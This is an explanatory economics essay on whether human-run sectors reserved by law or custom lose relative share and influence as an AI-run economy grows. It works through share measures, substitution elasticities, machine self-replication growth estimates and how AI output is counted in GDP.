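# Do protected human-run sectors lose influence when an AI-run economy outgrows them?

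## What does it mean for a protected sector to lose relative weight?

As AI systems become able to do more kinds of work, a society may reserve some activities for people. The usual candidates are courts, schools, nursing, parts of government and some farming. A law might require a human judge, a subsidy might cover the extra cost of a human teacher, and custom alone might keep priests human. AI systems would run much of the remaining economy, which could grow far faster than the reserved activities. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether people would keep their influence in such a society, partly because they disagree about what it means for an activity to become a smaller share of the economy when the activity itself has not been cut.

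Suppose a country reserves all judging for people, and its courts cost $5 billion a year in an economy of $1,000 billion, or one dollar in 200. Over some decades the rest of the economy grows a hundredfold, while the courts keep the same number of judges, clerks and cases and the same budget after inflation. They now account for about one dollar in 20,000. A much larger economy presumably also produces more disputes, and since the courts' caseload is fixed, the extra ones are handled elsewhere, perhaps through private arbitration by AI systems.

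The courts have and do as much as before, so their absolute weight has not changed, but their relative weight, which is their share of the whole, has fallen by about 99 percent.

The courts in this example are a protected human-run sector, meaning one in which law, subsidy or custom keeps people doing the work and making the decisions, even where AI could do so more cheaply. In the AI-run sector, AI systems do nearly all the work and make most operating decisions, regardless of who owns the operation. A data center owned by a teachers' pension fund is AI-run if AI systems operate it. Many firms today fit neither definition because people and AI systems work side by side in them.

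A sector is human-run only if people make its decisions. If judges merely sign AI-drafted rulings that nobody has read, the courts still employ people but have lost the human control that the law was supposed to protect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the economy-wide version of this condition a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while human control disappears. In the example, people do decide the cases, and the question is whether that is enough for the courts to keep their influence.

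There are several ways to measure a sector's relative weight. Its nominal share is its fraction of total spending or value added at current prices. Its real share is its fraction of total output, measured at the prices of a chosen base year. Its resource control is the fraction of energy, land, computing power, capital and investment decisions that it commands. These measures can change by different amounts. For example, if the rest of the economy outgrows the courts but judges' salaries keep up with other incomes, the courts' nominal share falls by less than their real share.

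### The human-run share and the labor share

Most economic models of advanced AI have no protected sector. They track the labor share, the part of national income that goes to human work. This overlaps with the human-run share, the part that comes from human-run sectors, but the two differ. An engineer's wages at an AI-run mine count only toward the labor share, while the return on a human-run hospital's buildings and scanners counts only toward the human-run share. Some income counts toward neither. A university with human teachers may own shares in a data center, and the dividends are capital income from the AI-run sector, although they add to the university's resources.

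Simple accounting connects the two shares. Suppose every activity belongs to one sector or the other. Let *h* be the human-run sector's nominal share, *a* the fraction of that sector's income that goes to wages, and *b* the same fraction in the AI-run sector. Then

labor share = *a* × *h* + *b* × (1 − *h*).

If the human-run sector makes up 10 percent of the economy (*h*) and spends 70 percent of its income on wages (*a*), while the rest of the economy spends 4 percent (*b*), the labor share of the whole economy is about 11 percent. Wages in the rest of the economy cannot be negative, so *h* can never exceed the labor share divided by *a*. If the labor share drops to 5 percent and *a* stays at 70 percent, the human-run sector can make up at most about 7 percent of the economy.

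Predictions of a vanishing labor share therefore imply that courts, schools and nursing will shrink relative to the economy, because wages are most of their cost. The implication is weaker for farming, where land and machinery take much of the income. If wages are 20 percent of a sector's income (*a* = 20 percent), a labor share of 5 percent across the economy still leaves room for a human-run share of 25 percent. A high labor share also doesn't mean that protected sectors are large, since it could come from well-paid people in AI-run firms while the court system is tiny.

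*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute can perform all economically valuable work, though some work that is not essential to growth may stay exclusively human. Wages approach the cost of the compute that would reproduce people's work, and labor's share of GDP converges to zero. People can keep working as before while their share of the economy becomes negligible, much as happens to the courts. But in this model, no legal ban on machines keeps the work human. A ban can hold the price of judging above the cost of the compute that could replace a judge, so the model's ceiling on wages does not automatically apply to a protected sector.

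Korinek and Suh, economists quoted in Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, model a society that keeps jobs such as priest and judge exclusively human after machines could do them. They find that a sufficient volume of these "nostalgic jobs" may keep labor scarce enough for wages to keep rising, though the society gives up a growing fraction of its output. Protecting courts alone would probably not be enough. Protection on that scale also slows the rest of the economy, whereas the court example took the hundredfold growth as given.

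The labor share can also fall in different ways. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines may gradually reduce their human share as AI improves, which lowers the labor share without affecting any activity reserved for people. Where firms are already either human-only or machine-only, cheaper AI production can abruptly eliminate the human-only firms. Legal protection would block only this abrupt decline, which results from competition between human-run and AI-run production.

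In Restrepo's economy, most income would go to the owners of computing resources, as Fortune (2026) reported, and those owners could be few or many. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates capital's share of income from how widely capital is owned. Once AI can replace people in every essential task, labor's share in its framework tends to zero and the share of physical capital, which includes compute and robots, tends to one. If every citizen held an equal stake in that capital, people could still receive all the income and be rich, though they might run almost none of the economy.

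Growiec and colleagues also sketch a "dual human–TAI economy", in which transformative AI (TAI) systems manage the proceeds of their own services and accumulate capital in parallel with people. Even if the AI systems respect human property, the researchers expect the older human economy's share to shrink gradually toward zero. This scenario is closer to the court example than any result about wages is, although the match is loose. Growiec and colleagues formally measure the split by who owns the capital, whereas the courts are set apart by who works and decides in them. They also deliberately leave preferences and markets unspecified, so their framework cannot show whether people's demand for human services would raise prices enough to slow the decline.

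### Relative and absolute disempowerment

A smaller share could matter even if the people in the protected sector are no worse off, because they could still lose influence over their society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control of their societies as AI replaces human effort in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less ability to steer their societies, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper applies this distinction to the economy, culture and the state.

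A protected sector can lose relative weight without its workers becoming poorer, because a small share of a large total can still be a comfortable income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives the example of Italians, who together earn less than the rest of the world but have higher wages than they would if they were the only people alive, because they gain from trade. The same essay gives the concentration of influence over the future as one of the main reasons to care about the labor share. It adds that a labor share that settled below 5 percent, or one that depended on a handful of star entertainers, would have much the same implications as a share of zero.

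The case for expecting a loss of influence depends on why institutions have served people reasonably well until now. Kulveit and colleagues credit both explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the implicit control that comes from economies, states and cultures needing people in order to function. An employer who needs workers has to offer terms they will accept. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' labor has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but that reason weakens if its revenue comes mainly from AI profits. Its incentive to respect voting rights may then fade even if those rights remain in law.

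Protecting a sector restores only some of this dependence on people. A law requiring judges to be human makes people necessary in the courts, but not in mining, engineering or the military. Its wider effect depends on whether the AI-run sector needs the courts, for instance because a contract between two AI-run firms is worthless unless a human judge can enforce it. If those firms can settle their disputes privately, human judges oversee a shrinking share of economic activity.

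Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking an "AI share of GDP" separately from the usual division between labor and capital. This measure would approximate the human-run share better than any labor statistic does, because it would distinguish AI's contribution from that of ordinary buildings and machines.

### Three premises and a conclusion

The worry that protected sectors will lose influence rests on three premises. Influence here means the ability to change what the economy and the state do, which is different from income or output.

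1. The AI-run sector grows much faster than the protected human-run sector.
2. The protected sector's share of the economy therefore falls.
3. Influence follows share.
The conclusion is that protecting the sector in absolute terms does not preserve its influence.

Premise 1 can be assessed using growth statistics and forecasts. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, at current prices, and that raw compute capacity grew by over 200 percent a year. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, puts the AI sector's nominal output at about $250 billion in 2025 and its quality-adjusted growth at roughly 2,600 percent a year. No court or school system grows nearly this fast. But these figures describe the production of AI services, and people may make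 most of the decisions at the firms that sell or use those services. The figures are therefore good evidence that the main input to an AI-run sector is growing extremely fast, but much weaker evidence that such a sector already exists.

For the real share, Premise 2 follows from arithmetic, because if one part of a total grows faster than the rest at fixed prices, the rest becomes a smaller fraction. The nominal share also depends on prices. The gap between 140 percent and 2,600 percent reflects how quickly the price of a given quality of AI output has been falling. If AI products become very cheap while a judge's time becomes expensive, the courts' share of spending could fall far less than their share of real output. The relevant evidence is the past record of slow-growing sectors and models of what people buy as they grow richer.

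Neither kind of evidence can establish premise 3, which is about power. A court's authority does not depend on the size of its budget, and a constitutional court that costs almost nothing can strike down a tax worth billions, provided that the government obeys. Historical cases in which a group or region lost economic weight can help show whether influence declines with it. The study of politics can help too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all run in the harmful direction and that the paper leaves out conflict and collective agency. People who see their influence slipping may organize, and their opposition could redirect the process. This objection does not refute the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it makes the outcome less certain than an extrapolation from incentives would imply.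 A hollow court poses a different problem for premise 3, since it would lose its influence while keeping its share.

The conclusion follows only if "share" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Suppose the courts' real share falls sharply while their nominal share holds steady because judges' pay keeps rising. The courts have lost little influence if influence depends on money, but they may have lost a great deal if it depends on control over energy, land and compute. Spending figures would not show that loss.

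The argument also assumes that the protection lasts. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that many of the niches that would sustain demand for human work after machines can do everything are likely to be temporary, as people get used to AI services and as law and regulation adapt. Nottingham notes that high human wages are also a standing incentive to automate the work. A sector that lost its legal reservation would lose absolute weight, which the court example ruled out by assumption. In practice, a loss of relative weight may lead to a loss of absolute weight, because a legislature can repeal the statute that keeps judges human, and a sector with little influence would find it hard to stop the repeal.

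## How fast does a sector's share fall when the rest grows faster?

How far the human-run sector's real share falls is a matter of compounding. Let H be the yearly output of the human-run sector and A that of the AI-run sector, both valued at the prices of one base year. If H grows at the yearly rate g_H and A at the rate g_A, the ratio H/A changes each year by the factor

(1 + g_H) / (1 + g_A).

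Suppose the two sectors start out equal and the human-run one grows 2 percent a year. If the AI-run sector grows 10 percent a year, the ratio of human-run to AI-run output is multiplied by 1.02/1.10 each year, a fall of about 7 percent. The human-run sector's share of total output falls from 50 percent to about 18 percent after 20 years and 2 percent after 50. If the AI-run sector grows 30 percent a year, the human-run share is about 0.8 percent after 20 years. In both cases, the human-run sector's own output grows by about half over the first 20 years.

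A large head start delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. If AI-run activity made up only 1 percent of output today and grew 30 percent a year, it would match the size of a human-run sector growing 2 percent a year in about 19 years. If it grew 10 percent a year, it would take about 61 years. From then on, the human-run share would follow the same path as in the example of equal sectors.

A temporary difference in growth rates can have a lasting effect on a sector's share. If a human-run sector grew 2 percent a year while an AI-run sector of the same initial size grew 30 percent a year for ten years and then slowed to 2 percent, the human-run sector would drop to about 8 percent of output and stay there. To win back its share, it would have to grow faster than the AI-run sector.

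Growth of two percent a year may be too high an assumption for a protected sector. Technology has raised labor productivity in developed countries at roughly that rate since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Much of that progress came from handing tasks over to machines, which protection forbids. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that American business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no further tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, even though the existing machines kept improving. The estimate is rough, because they used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in which years. But a law that keeps people teaching and judging would put schools and courts in a similar position, since their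 staff could have better tools but could not hand over the work itself.

The human-run sector's growth rate has little effect on its share, and the AI-run sector's growth rate matters much more. If the human-run sector did not grow while the AI-run sector grew 10 percent a year, the human-run sector's share after 20 years would be 13 percent instead of 18.

### Machines that build machines

Growth of 30 percent a year would be far outside the experience of any rich country. The case for expecting it starts from the fact that nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubles its factories without doubling its workforce gets much less than twice the output, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. If machines could do all the work of making more machines, this limit would disappear. Forethought expresses the idea in one equation, which Trammell and Korinek also use in a slightly different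 form:

K(t+1) − K(t) = s × m × K(t) − δ × K(t)

Here K(t) is the number of machines at the start of year t, and m (written A in both sources) is the number of new machines that one machine could build in a year if it did nothing else. The fraction of machine time used to build machines rather than serve consumers is s, and δ is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Dividing the yearly change in the number of machines by K(t) gives a growth rate of s × m − δ.

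If a machine working full time can build one copy of itself a year (m = 1), each machine spends half its time building copies (s = 0.5), and a tenth of all machines wear out each year (δ = 0.1), the stock grows 40 percent a year. If the owners want more consumer goods and cut s to 0.2, the stock grows 10 percent a year. The number of people does not appear in the equation, so growth does not slow down as machines outnumber them. If engineers, human or AI, keep improving m, the growth rate rises.

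Protecting some sectors does not by itself prevent the rest of the economy from growing much faster. Trammell and Korinek point out that only the production of machines has to run without people for this to happen, while the production of consumer goods and services can still require them. A country could keep all its teachers, nurses and judges human and still have a machine sector that doubles every year or two, provided that no machine factory depends on their work.

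In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast real machines could copy themselves, using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all human work, replaces every worker with robots and computing power, and otherwise freezes technology at its 2017 level. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole network of mines, mills, power plants and factories could reproduce itself.

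*The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives the detailed version of the calculation. With allowances for construction delays and costlier mining, the machine economy could double in nine months to 1.2 years if the owners reinvest everything, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. With more ordinary saving, doubling takes 1.2 to 2.2 years, or growth of roughly 38 to 77 percent a year. Even the slowest of these rates would reduce the human-run sector in the example of equal sectors to about a quarter of one percent of output after 20 years.

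The cost of the robots hardly affects the result. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's factory hours. Heavy capital that is slow to build, such as buildings, machinery and power plants, limits how fast the economy can grow.

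Other calculations also suggest that growth could be very fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, finds growth of more than 30 percent a year in a simple model with no technological progress, as long as an AI system that replaces a worker is cheap enough to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that the robot population might double within months even if revenue from existing robots had to pay for new ones. All of these results assume AI that can do essentially all the work involved in production. They are good evidence that physical production could grow very fast after full automation, but they don't indicate when full automation will arrive.

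### What could slow the machines down

Robot production is growing much more slowly than these calculations would allow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that it doubles about every three years on average, or grows 26 percent a year, and that output cannot rise much above this trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move precisely, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is still about 30 times current humanoid output, and Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

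Binder also expects growth to start slowly, even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, because today's economy is set up to make consumer goods and services and has few of the machine tools a robot economy would need. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. These obstacles delay or narrow the gap in growth rates, but a sector that doubles every two years still grows about 41 percent a year.

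Natural resources could be a harder limit. Trammell and Korinek show that if production needs land or minerals and nothing can replace them, growth eventually stops, however capable the machines are. They think this is unlikely soon, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface. In the milder case they examine, land keeps a constant 5 percent of income and slows growth without stopping it. Technological progress of 1 percent a year would then produce steady growth of about 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent before automation.

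The more serious disagreement is about whether machines can do every necessary task. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a chain of tasks in which the scarcest task limits total output, so unlimited computing power is of little use if people still have to do one slow step, or "weak link". In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the entire economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

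Binder replies that the people freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, output could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes those people are able and willing to switch, and courts and schools would be competing to hire them. But if Binder is right about the 20-fold expansion and Jones and Tonetti are right that growth then stalls, a human-run sector that started out the same size as the AI-run sector and didn't grow would already be down to about 5 percent of their combined output. The human-run share could stay high only if the tasks that still need people held back the AI-run sector early on.

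Slow growth in the economy as a whole would not show that protected sectors had kept pace with the AI-run ones. In Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in the American computer industry rose 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, while productivity across all private business rose only 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. The computer industry's gains did not make overall productivity grow quickly, partly because its products became so cheap that they never took up much of total spending.

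### When prices change

Valuing output at fixed prices means counting the thousandth unit of AI output as just as valuable as the first. If AI output becomes cheaper as it multiplies, the effect on spending depends on how willing people are to use it in place of human-run output. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two goods when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For example, σ is high if most people would swap a human tutor for a slightly cheaper AI tutor, and low if they insist on some of each almost regardless of price.

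The simplest model that includes σ is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Choose units so that H and A both equal 1 at the start, and suppose that people initially spend the same amount on each. Their satisfaction U is then

U = (H^ρ + A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Buyers shift their money between the two goods until the last dollar spent on each adds the same satisfaction. The relative price must therefore equal the ratio of the goods' marginal utilities, meaning the satisfaction that one more unit of each would add. Differentiating U gives

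p_H / p_A = (H/A)^(ρ − 1) = (H/A)^(−1/σ).

Multiplying both sides by H/A turns the price ratio into a spending ratio:

(p_H × H) / (p_A × A) = (H/A)^((σ − 1)/σ).

If the sectors start with unequal shares, the right-hand side is multiplied by a constant. At fixed prices the spending ratio would be H/A, so the exponent (σ − 1)/σ determines how much of the decline in relative output carries over into spending. At σ = 2 the exponent is one half, so the spending ratio takes twice as long as the output ratio to fall by a given proportion. At σ = 1.25 the exponent is one fifth, and it takes five times as long.

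At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and spending does not shift. Forethought describes this borderline case, in which the value of one more AI product halves every time the quantity doubles, so the lower price offsets the larger quantity. Below 1 the exponent is negative. The value of one more AI product then falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles, so the human-run sector's share of spending rises even as its share of output falls sharply.

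Suppose the human-run sector starts with half of all spending, and its output stays fixed while AI-run output grows 1,000-fold. That growth would take about 26 years at 30 percent a year, or 72 years at 10 percent.

| σ | Price of human-run output relative to AI-run output (start = 1) | Human-run share of spending | Human-run share at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
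| 0.8 | about 5,600 | 85% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | about 250 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | about 32 | 3% | 0.1% |

The two sectors produce the same quantities in every row, yet the human-run share of spending ranges from nearly everything to almost nothing. The share is most sensitive to σ near 1, falling from 85 percent at σ = 0.8 to 20 percent at σ = 1.25. Whether premise 2 holds for the nominal share therefore depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1.

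The same threshold appears in a standard growth model from *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2007), in which productivity rises at different speeds in different sectors. If σ is below 1, the workers who make consumer goods and services gradually move to the sector where productivity grows most slowly. Trammell and Korinek also work through the case of σ = 1, in which machines multiply rapidly while labor keeps a constant share of income, but they set it aside because σ would have to be exactly 1.

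A product's share of income can fall even when its quantity grows quickly. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. They take this as a sign that σ is well below 1 and use 0.3 in their own model.

Jones and Tonetti's value does not apply directly to courts or schools. Their σ describes how well one task can replace another in making a product. A firm with more computing power, for example, still needs someone to decide what to compute. The σ in the table describes how readily people would accept an AI-run service in place of a human-run one. Better computers were poor substitutes for judges because they could not decide cases, but an AI arbitrator that can settle the same dispute may be a close substitute.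 So σ between human-run and AI-run services could be high in the future even though σ among tasks was low in the past.

### What the model leaves out

Perhaps the most important omission is that σ may change, since people may get used to AI services. Suppose σ is 0.8 while AI-run output grows tenfold, then 2 while it grows another hundredfold. The human-run share of spending would first rise from 50 percent to 64 percent, then fall to about 15 percent. A country that saw spending on teachers and judges rise early in an AI boom could easily, and wrongly, conclude that their share was safe.

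The high relative prices in the table would also strengthen the incentive to automate that Nottingham describes, which is another reason to expect σ to rise. Estimates of σ from past shifts in spending come from periods when machines could not replace most human work. But σ could fall if people eventually have all the AI-made goods they want.

The two-good model also leaves out new products, which could draw spending away from existing human-run services however scarce those services are. And it assumes that rich and poor people spend the same fraction of their income on each good when they face the same prices. If people spend a larger fraction on human-run services as they grow richer, the model will understate the human-run share.

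Human-run output need not stay fixed either, since people can use machines without handing over their work to them. A judge with AI researchers, for example, could hear more cases. With σ = 1, as in Trammell and Korinek's example, if machines account for a third of the contribution to a service and people for the rest, machine growth of 30 percent a year would raise the service's output by about 10 percent a year. The human-run sector would then grow much faster than 2 percent a year but still more slowly than the machines, so its share at fixed prices would keep falling, though more slowly.

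Finally, the model assumes that prices reflect what people are willing to pay. Many sectors that a society might protect do not sell their services in a market. For example, a legislature sets the courts' budget and may hold it at $5 billion after inflation, even if citizens would pay far more for a human judge as other goods became cheap. The courts' share of spending would then fall every year that the rest of the economy grew, whatever the value of σ.

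## Which share measures a sector's weight?

A human-run sector's share can rise on one measure while falling on another. Suppose human-run and AI-run activities start with equal spending, output and electricity use. Over some years, human-run output and electricity use stay the same while AI-run output grows 100-fold. Each unit of AI-run output now needs a twentieth as much electricity as before, so the AI-run sector's electricity use grows fivefold. The price of AI-run output relative to human-run output falls to 1/200 of its old level, as it would if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, were a little below 1.

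| Measure | Human-run share at the start | Human-run share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal share (spending) | 50% | 67% |
| Real share (output at starting prices) | 50% | 1% |
| Share of electricity | 50% | 17% |

Each measure reflects a different kind of power. The nominal share shows who receives the money, and so who can hire staff and bid for land or electricity. With two-thirds of all spending, people in the human-run sector could afford far more electricity than they use. The sector's real share falls to 1 percent, so AI systems supply nearly everything by volume and people depend on them much more than before. Resource control, which the table represents by electricity alone, is the closest measure of the physical ability to build things and keep growing.

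A large nominal share gives a sector a claim on resources, but the sector may not use that claim to gain influence. Teachers may spend their salaries on restaurant meals while the owners of AI-run factories put their revenue into power plants. Some human-run institutions also can't spend freely. A court, for example, can't buy a power plant, however large its budget is.

### Estimating AI output in the United States

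The AI side of this comparison is hard to measure because national accounts spread AI across industries such as cloud computing, software and professional services. Korinek and McKelvey estimate it for the United States. They work out how many hours each type of chip ran from projections of data centers' power use and data on how common each type is and how much power it draws. They then multiply those hours by the lowest contract price for renting the chip, which gives a value for all AI computing, including what companies do on their own chips. They also use these data to express total computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

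By this method, American spending on AI compute was $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. Computing power grew faster, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 10.7 million, or about 213 percent a year, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey estimate worldwide spending from chip sales. They find that the two methods agree once they allow for the difference in geography, although worldwide spending grew faster than American spending, by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025.

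These figures leave out improvements in the AI models themselves. To include those improvements, Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all computing power goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to training and research. For inference, they track the monthly change in the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. The price per token (roughly a fragment of a word) falls by about 97 percent a year. But models' answers to benchmark questions become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price of AI output falls by about 94 percent a year, or a factor of 16.

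Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before, so inference output grew about 39-fold a year. For training, Korinek and McKelvey rely on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. On that estimate, training output grew nearly ninefold a year. Weighting the two by spending gives combined growth of 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025.

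The speed of AI's growth in 2025 therefore depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure of American AI activity | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs | 102% |
| Spending on compute | 142% |
| Computing power | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted output | 2,271% |

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that little evidence exists for the even split between training and inference. A different split would change the total, but growth would still be very fast because training output alone grew nearly ninefold. They also assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed stable, because they estimate spending from computing costs but adjust it using customer prices. If companies had cut their margins, some of the fall in prices would reflect lower profits instead of better technology. This could explain only a small part of the 16-fold fall, since a company that gave up a gross margin of 50 percent entirely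 would only cut its price in half.

A more serious problem is that the measure uses benchmark scores as a proxy for economic value. The blog Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point, so a 2,000 percent increase in quality-adjusted output need not raise value by the same percentage. Korinek and McKelvey agree that the link between benchmark scores and value is uncertain. Their quality-adjusted figure is better evidence of what the AI sector could do than of how much its customers have gained.

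### AI as a separate economy

Spending on compute is not a true share of GDP, because GDP counts final output and much AI computing is an input that businesses use to make something else. Korinek and McKelvey handle this by imagining that every data center and AI laboratory sits on an island that trades with the human economy. The island exports AI services and imports electricity and human labor. Training a model counts as investment in "model capital", much as building a factory counts as investment for a country. The island also imports chips and buildings, but these count both as imports and as investment, so they cancel out in its GDP.

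The island's GDP, called AI GDP, is the value of its final products minus its imports. The 2025 estimate adds $164.4 billion of AI services and $109.6 billion of training, then subtracts $11.9 billion for electricity and about $11.3 billion for labor, to get $250.7 billion. The services figure is rough because it assumes that companies charge 1.5 times the cost of the computing they use for inference.

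American GDP was roughly $31 trillion in 2025, so AI GDP was about 0.8 percent of it, and spending on compute about 0.7 percent. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI GDP to the revenue of American passenger airlines. The rest of the economy did not visibly speed up either. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put real GDP growth at 2.1 percent for 2025. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that growth would have been about 4 percentage points higher that year if all the quality improvements in AI had passed directly into final output, but they treat this as an upper bound.

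AI GDP differs from the output of an AI-run sector. If a judge subscribes to an AI research tool, the subscription adds to AI GDP even though the court is human-run. If AI systems run a copper mine, AI GDP includes the AI services that the mine buys but leaves out most of the value of the copper. AI systems could run most businesses while AI GDP stayed small if their services were cheap enough, so a low AI GDP is weak evidence that human-run sectors still dominate.

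AI's nominal share could also rise abruptly. Korinek and McKelvey argue that buyers now compare an AI model's price with those of earlier models, which keeps pushing prices down. Once AI can replace workers across the economy, buyers may compare its price with wages instead. Prices might then fall more slowly or even rise, and spending on AI would start to reflect the growth in its capacity.

### Why a real share depends on the base year

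Korinek and McKelvey also calculate that AI GDP, measured in 2023 dollars, grew from $41.9 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, about the size of the entire American economy. In 2025 dollars, the same growth is from about $340 million to $250.7 billion. Both calculations are correct. When prices change this much, a sector's apparent size depends on which year's prices are used.

Suppose, for example, that a country produces only court hearings and AI services and spends $10,000 a year on each. In the second year, the number and price of hearings stay the same, but the price of AI services falls 16-fold, so $10,000 buys 16 times as many. At first-year prices, the second year's AI services are worth $160,000, and the hearings' share of output falls from 50 percent to 6 percent. At second-year prices, the first year's AI services are worth only $625, and the hearings' share falls from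 94 percent to 50 percent.

In both calculations, AI services grew 16-fold relative to hearings, but the hearings' starting and final shares differ. The same is true of the CES table in the previous section. At closing prices, the human-run share of output for σ = 0.8 falls from 99.98 percent to 85 percent, instead of from 50 percent to 0.1 percent.

Computers caused this problem in official statistics long before AI did. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, a Federal Reserve paper, Whelan (2000) calculated US real GDP growth for 1998 using different base years. Growth was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The earlier base years give more weight to computers, which were very expensive then and whose output later grew fastest.

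The Bureau of Economic Analysis dealt with this in 1996 by adopting a chained index, which updates the prices every period. It calculates each period's growth twice, once at the old prices and once at the new ones, and takes the geometric mean:

growth factor = √(growth factor at old prices × growth factor at new prices).

In the example, total output grows 8.5-fold at first-year prices, from $20,000 to $170,000. At second-year prices it grows 1.88-fold, from $10,625 to $20,000. The chained index is the square root of 8.5 × 1.88, or about 4, so it shows fourfold growth whichever year is the base.

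The drawback is that the parts no longer add up to the whole. In first-year dollars, fourfold growth from $20,000 gives a total of $80,000, but AI services alone are worth $160,000, so their "share" of the total would be 200 percent.

Real data have the same defect in a milder form. Whelan added up the 24 categories of American equipment investment in 1992 dollars and got 15 percent more than the official chained total for 1998, and 46 percent more for 1960. The gap generally widens with distance from the base year. In FRED's *Real gross domestic product* (2026), a series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, one such gap for GDP in 2017 dollars widened from $42 billion in 2021 to $209 billion in 2025, which is less than 1 percent of GDP. A much larger AI sector with falling prices could make the gap far wider.

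Whelan recommends two alternatives to real shares. Analysts can use nominal shares to measure how a country divides its spending. Information-processing equipment had a nominal share of 34 percent of American equipment investment in 1998, compared with real shares of 48 percent at 1992 prices and 85 percent at 1960 prices. To measure which sector is driving growth, analysts can calculate each sector's contribution, which is approximately its share of spending multiplied by its growth rate. If a human-run sector has 80 percent of spending and grows 1 percent a year, while an AI-run sector has 20 percent and grows 30 percent, the human-run sector contributes only about 12 percent of total growth.

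### When new goods slow measured growth

A chained index avoids the choice of a base year, but total growth can still be a poor guide to changes within the economy. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, whose quantity grows 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose quantity soon grows at a steady 1 percent a year. Food keeps growing as fast as before and people now have music too, so they are better off. Yet GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent, because people shift nearly all their spending to quartets.

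The shift happens because people can get only so much satisfaction from food. In Trammell's model, the satisfaction from a quantity c of either good is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ), with θ greater than 1.

Here ū is the most satisfaction the good can provide, and c̄ is a constant that makes the satisfaction from consuming nothing equal to zero. When both goods are plentiful, the ratio of spending on food to spending on quartets is roughly proportional to the ratio of their quantities, raised to the power 1 − θ. The quantity of food grows about 4 percent a year faster than the quantity of music, so if θ is 2, the spending ratio falls about 4 percent a year. The CES model with σ = 1/θ gives the same pattern.

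In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) reach the same result in a version where labor produces both goods. The quartets' share of spending approaches 100 percent, even though their output falls ever further behind that of food. If human players performed the quartets and AI systems grew the food, someone looking only at spending and GDP growth would see a thriving human-run sector in a sluggish economy and miss the rapid growth in the AI-run sector.

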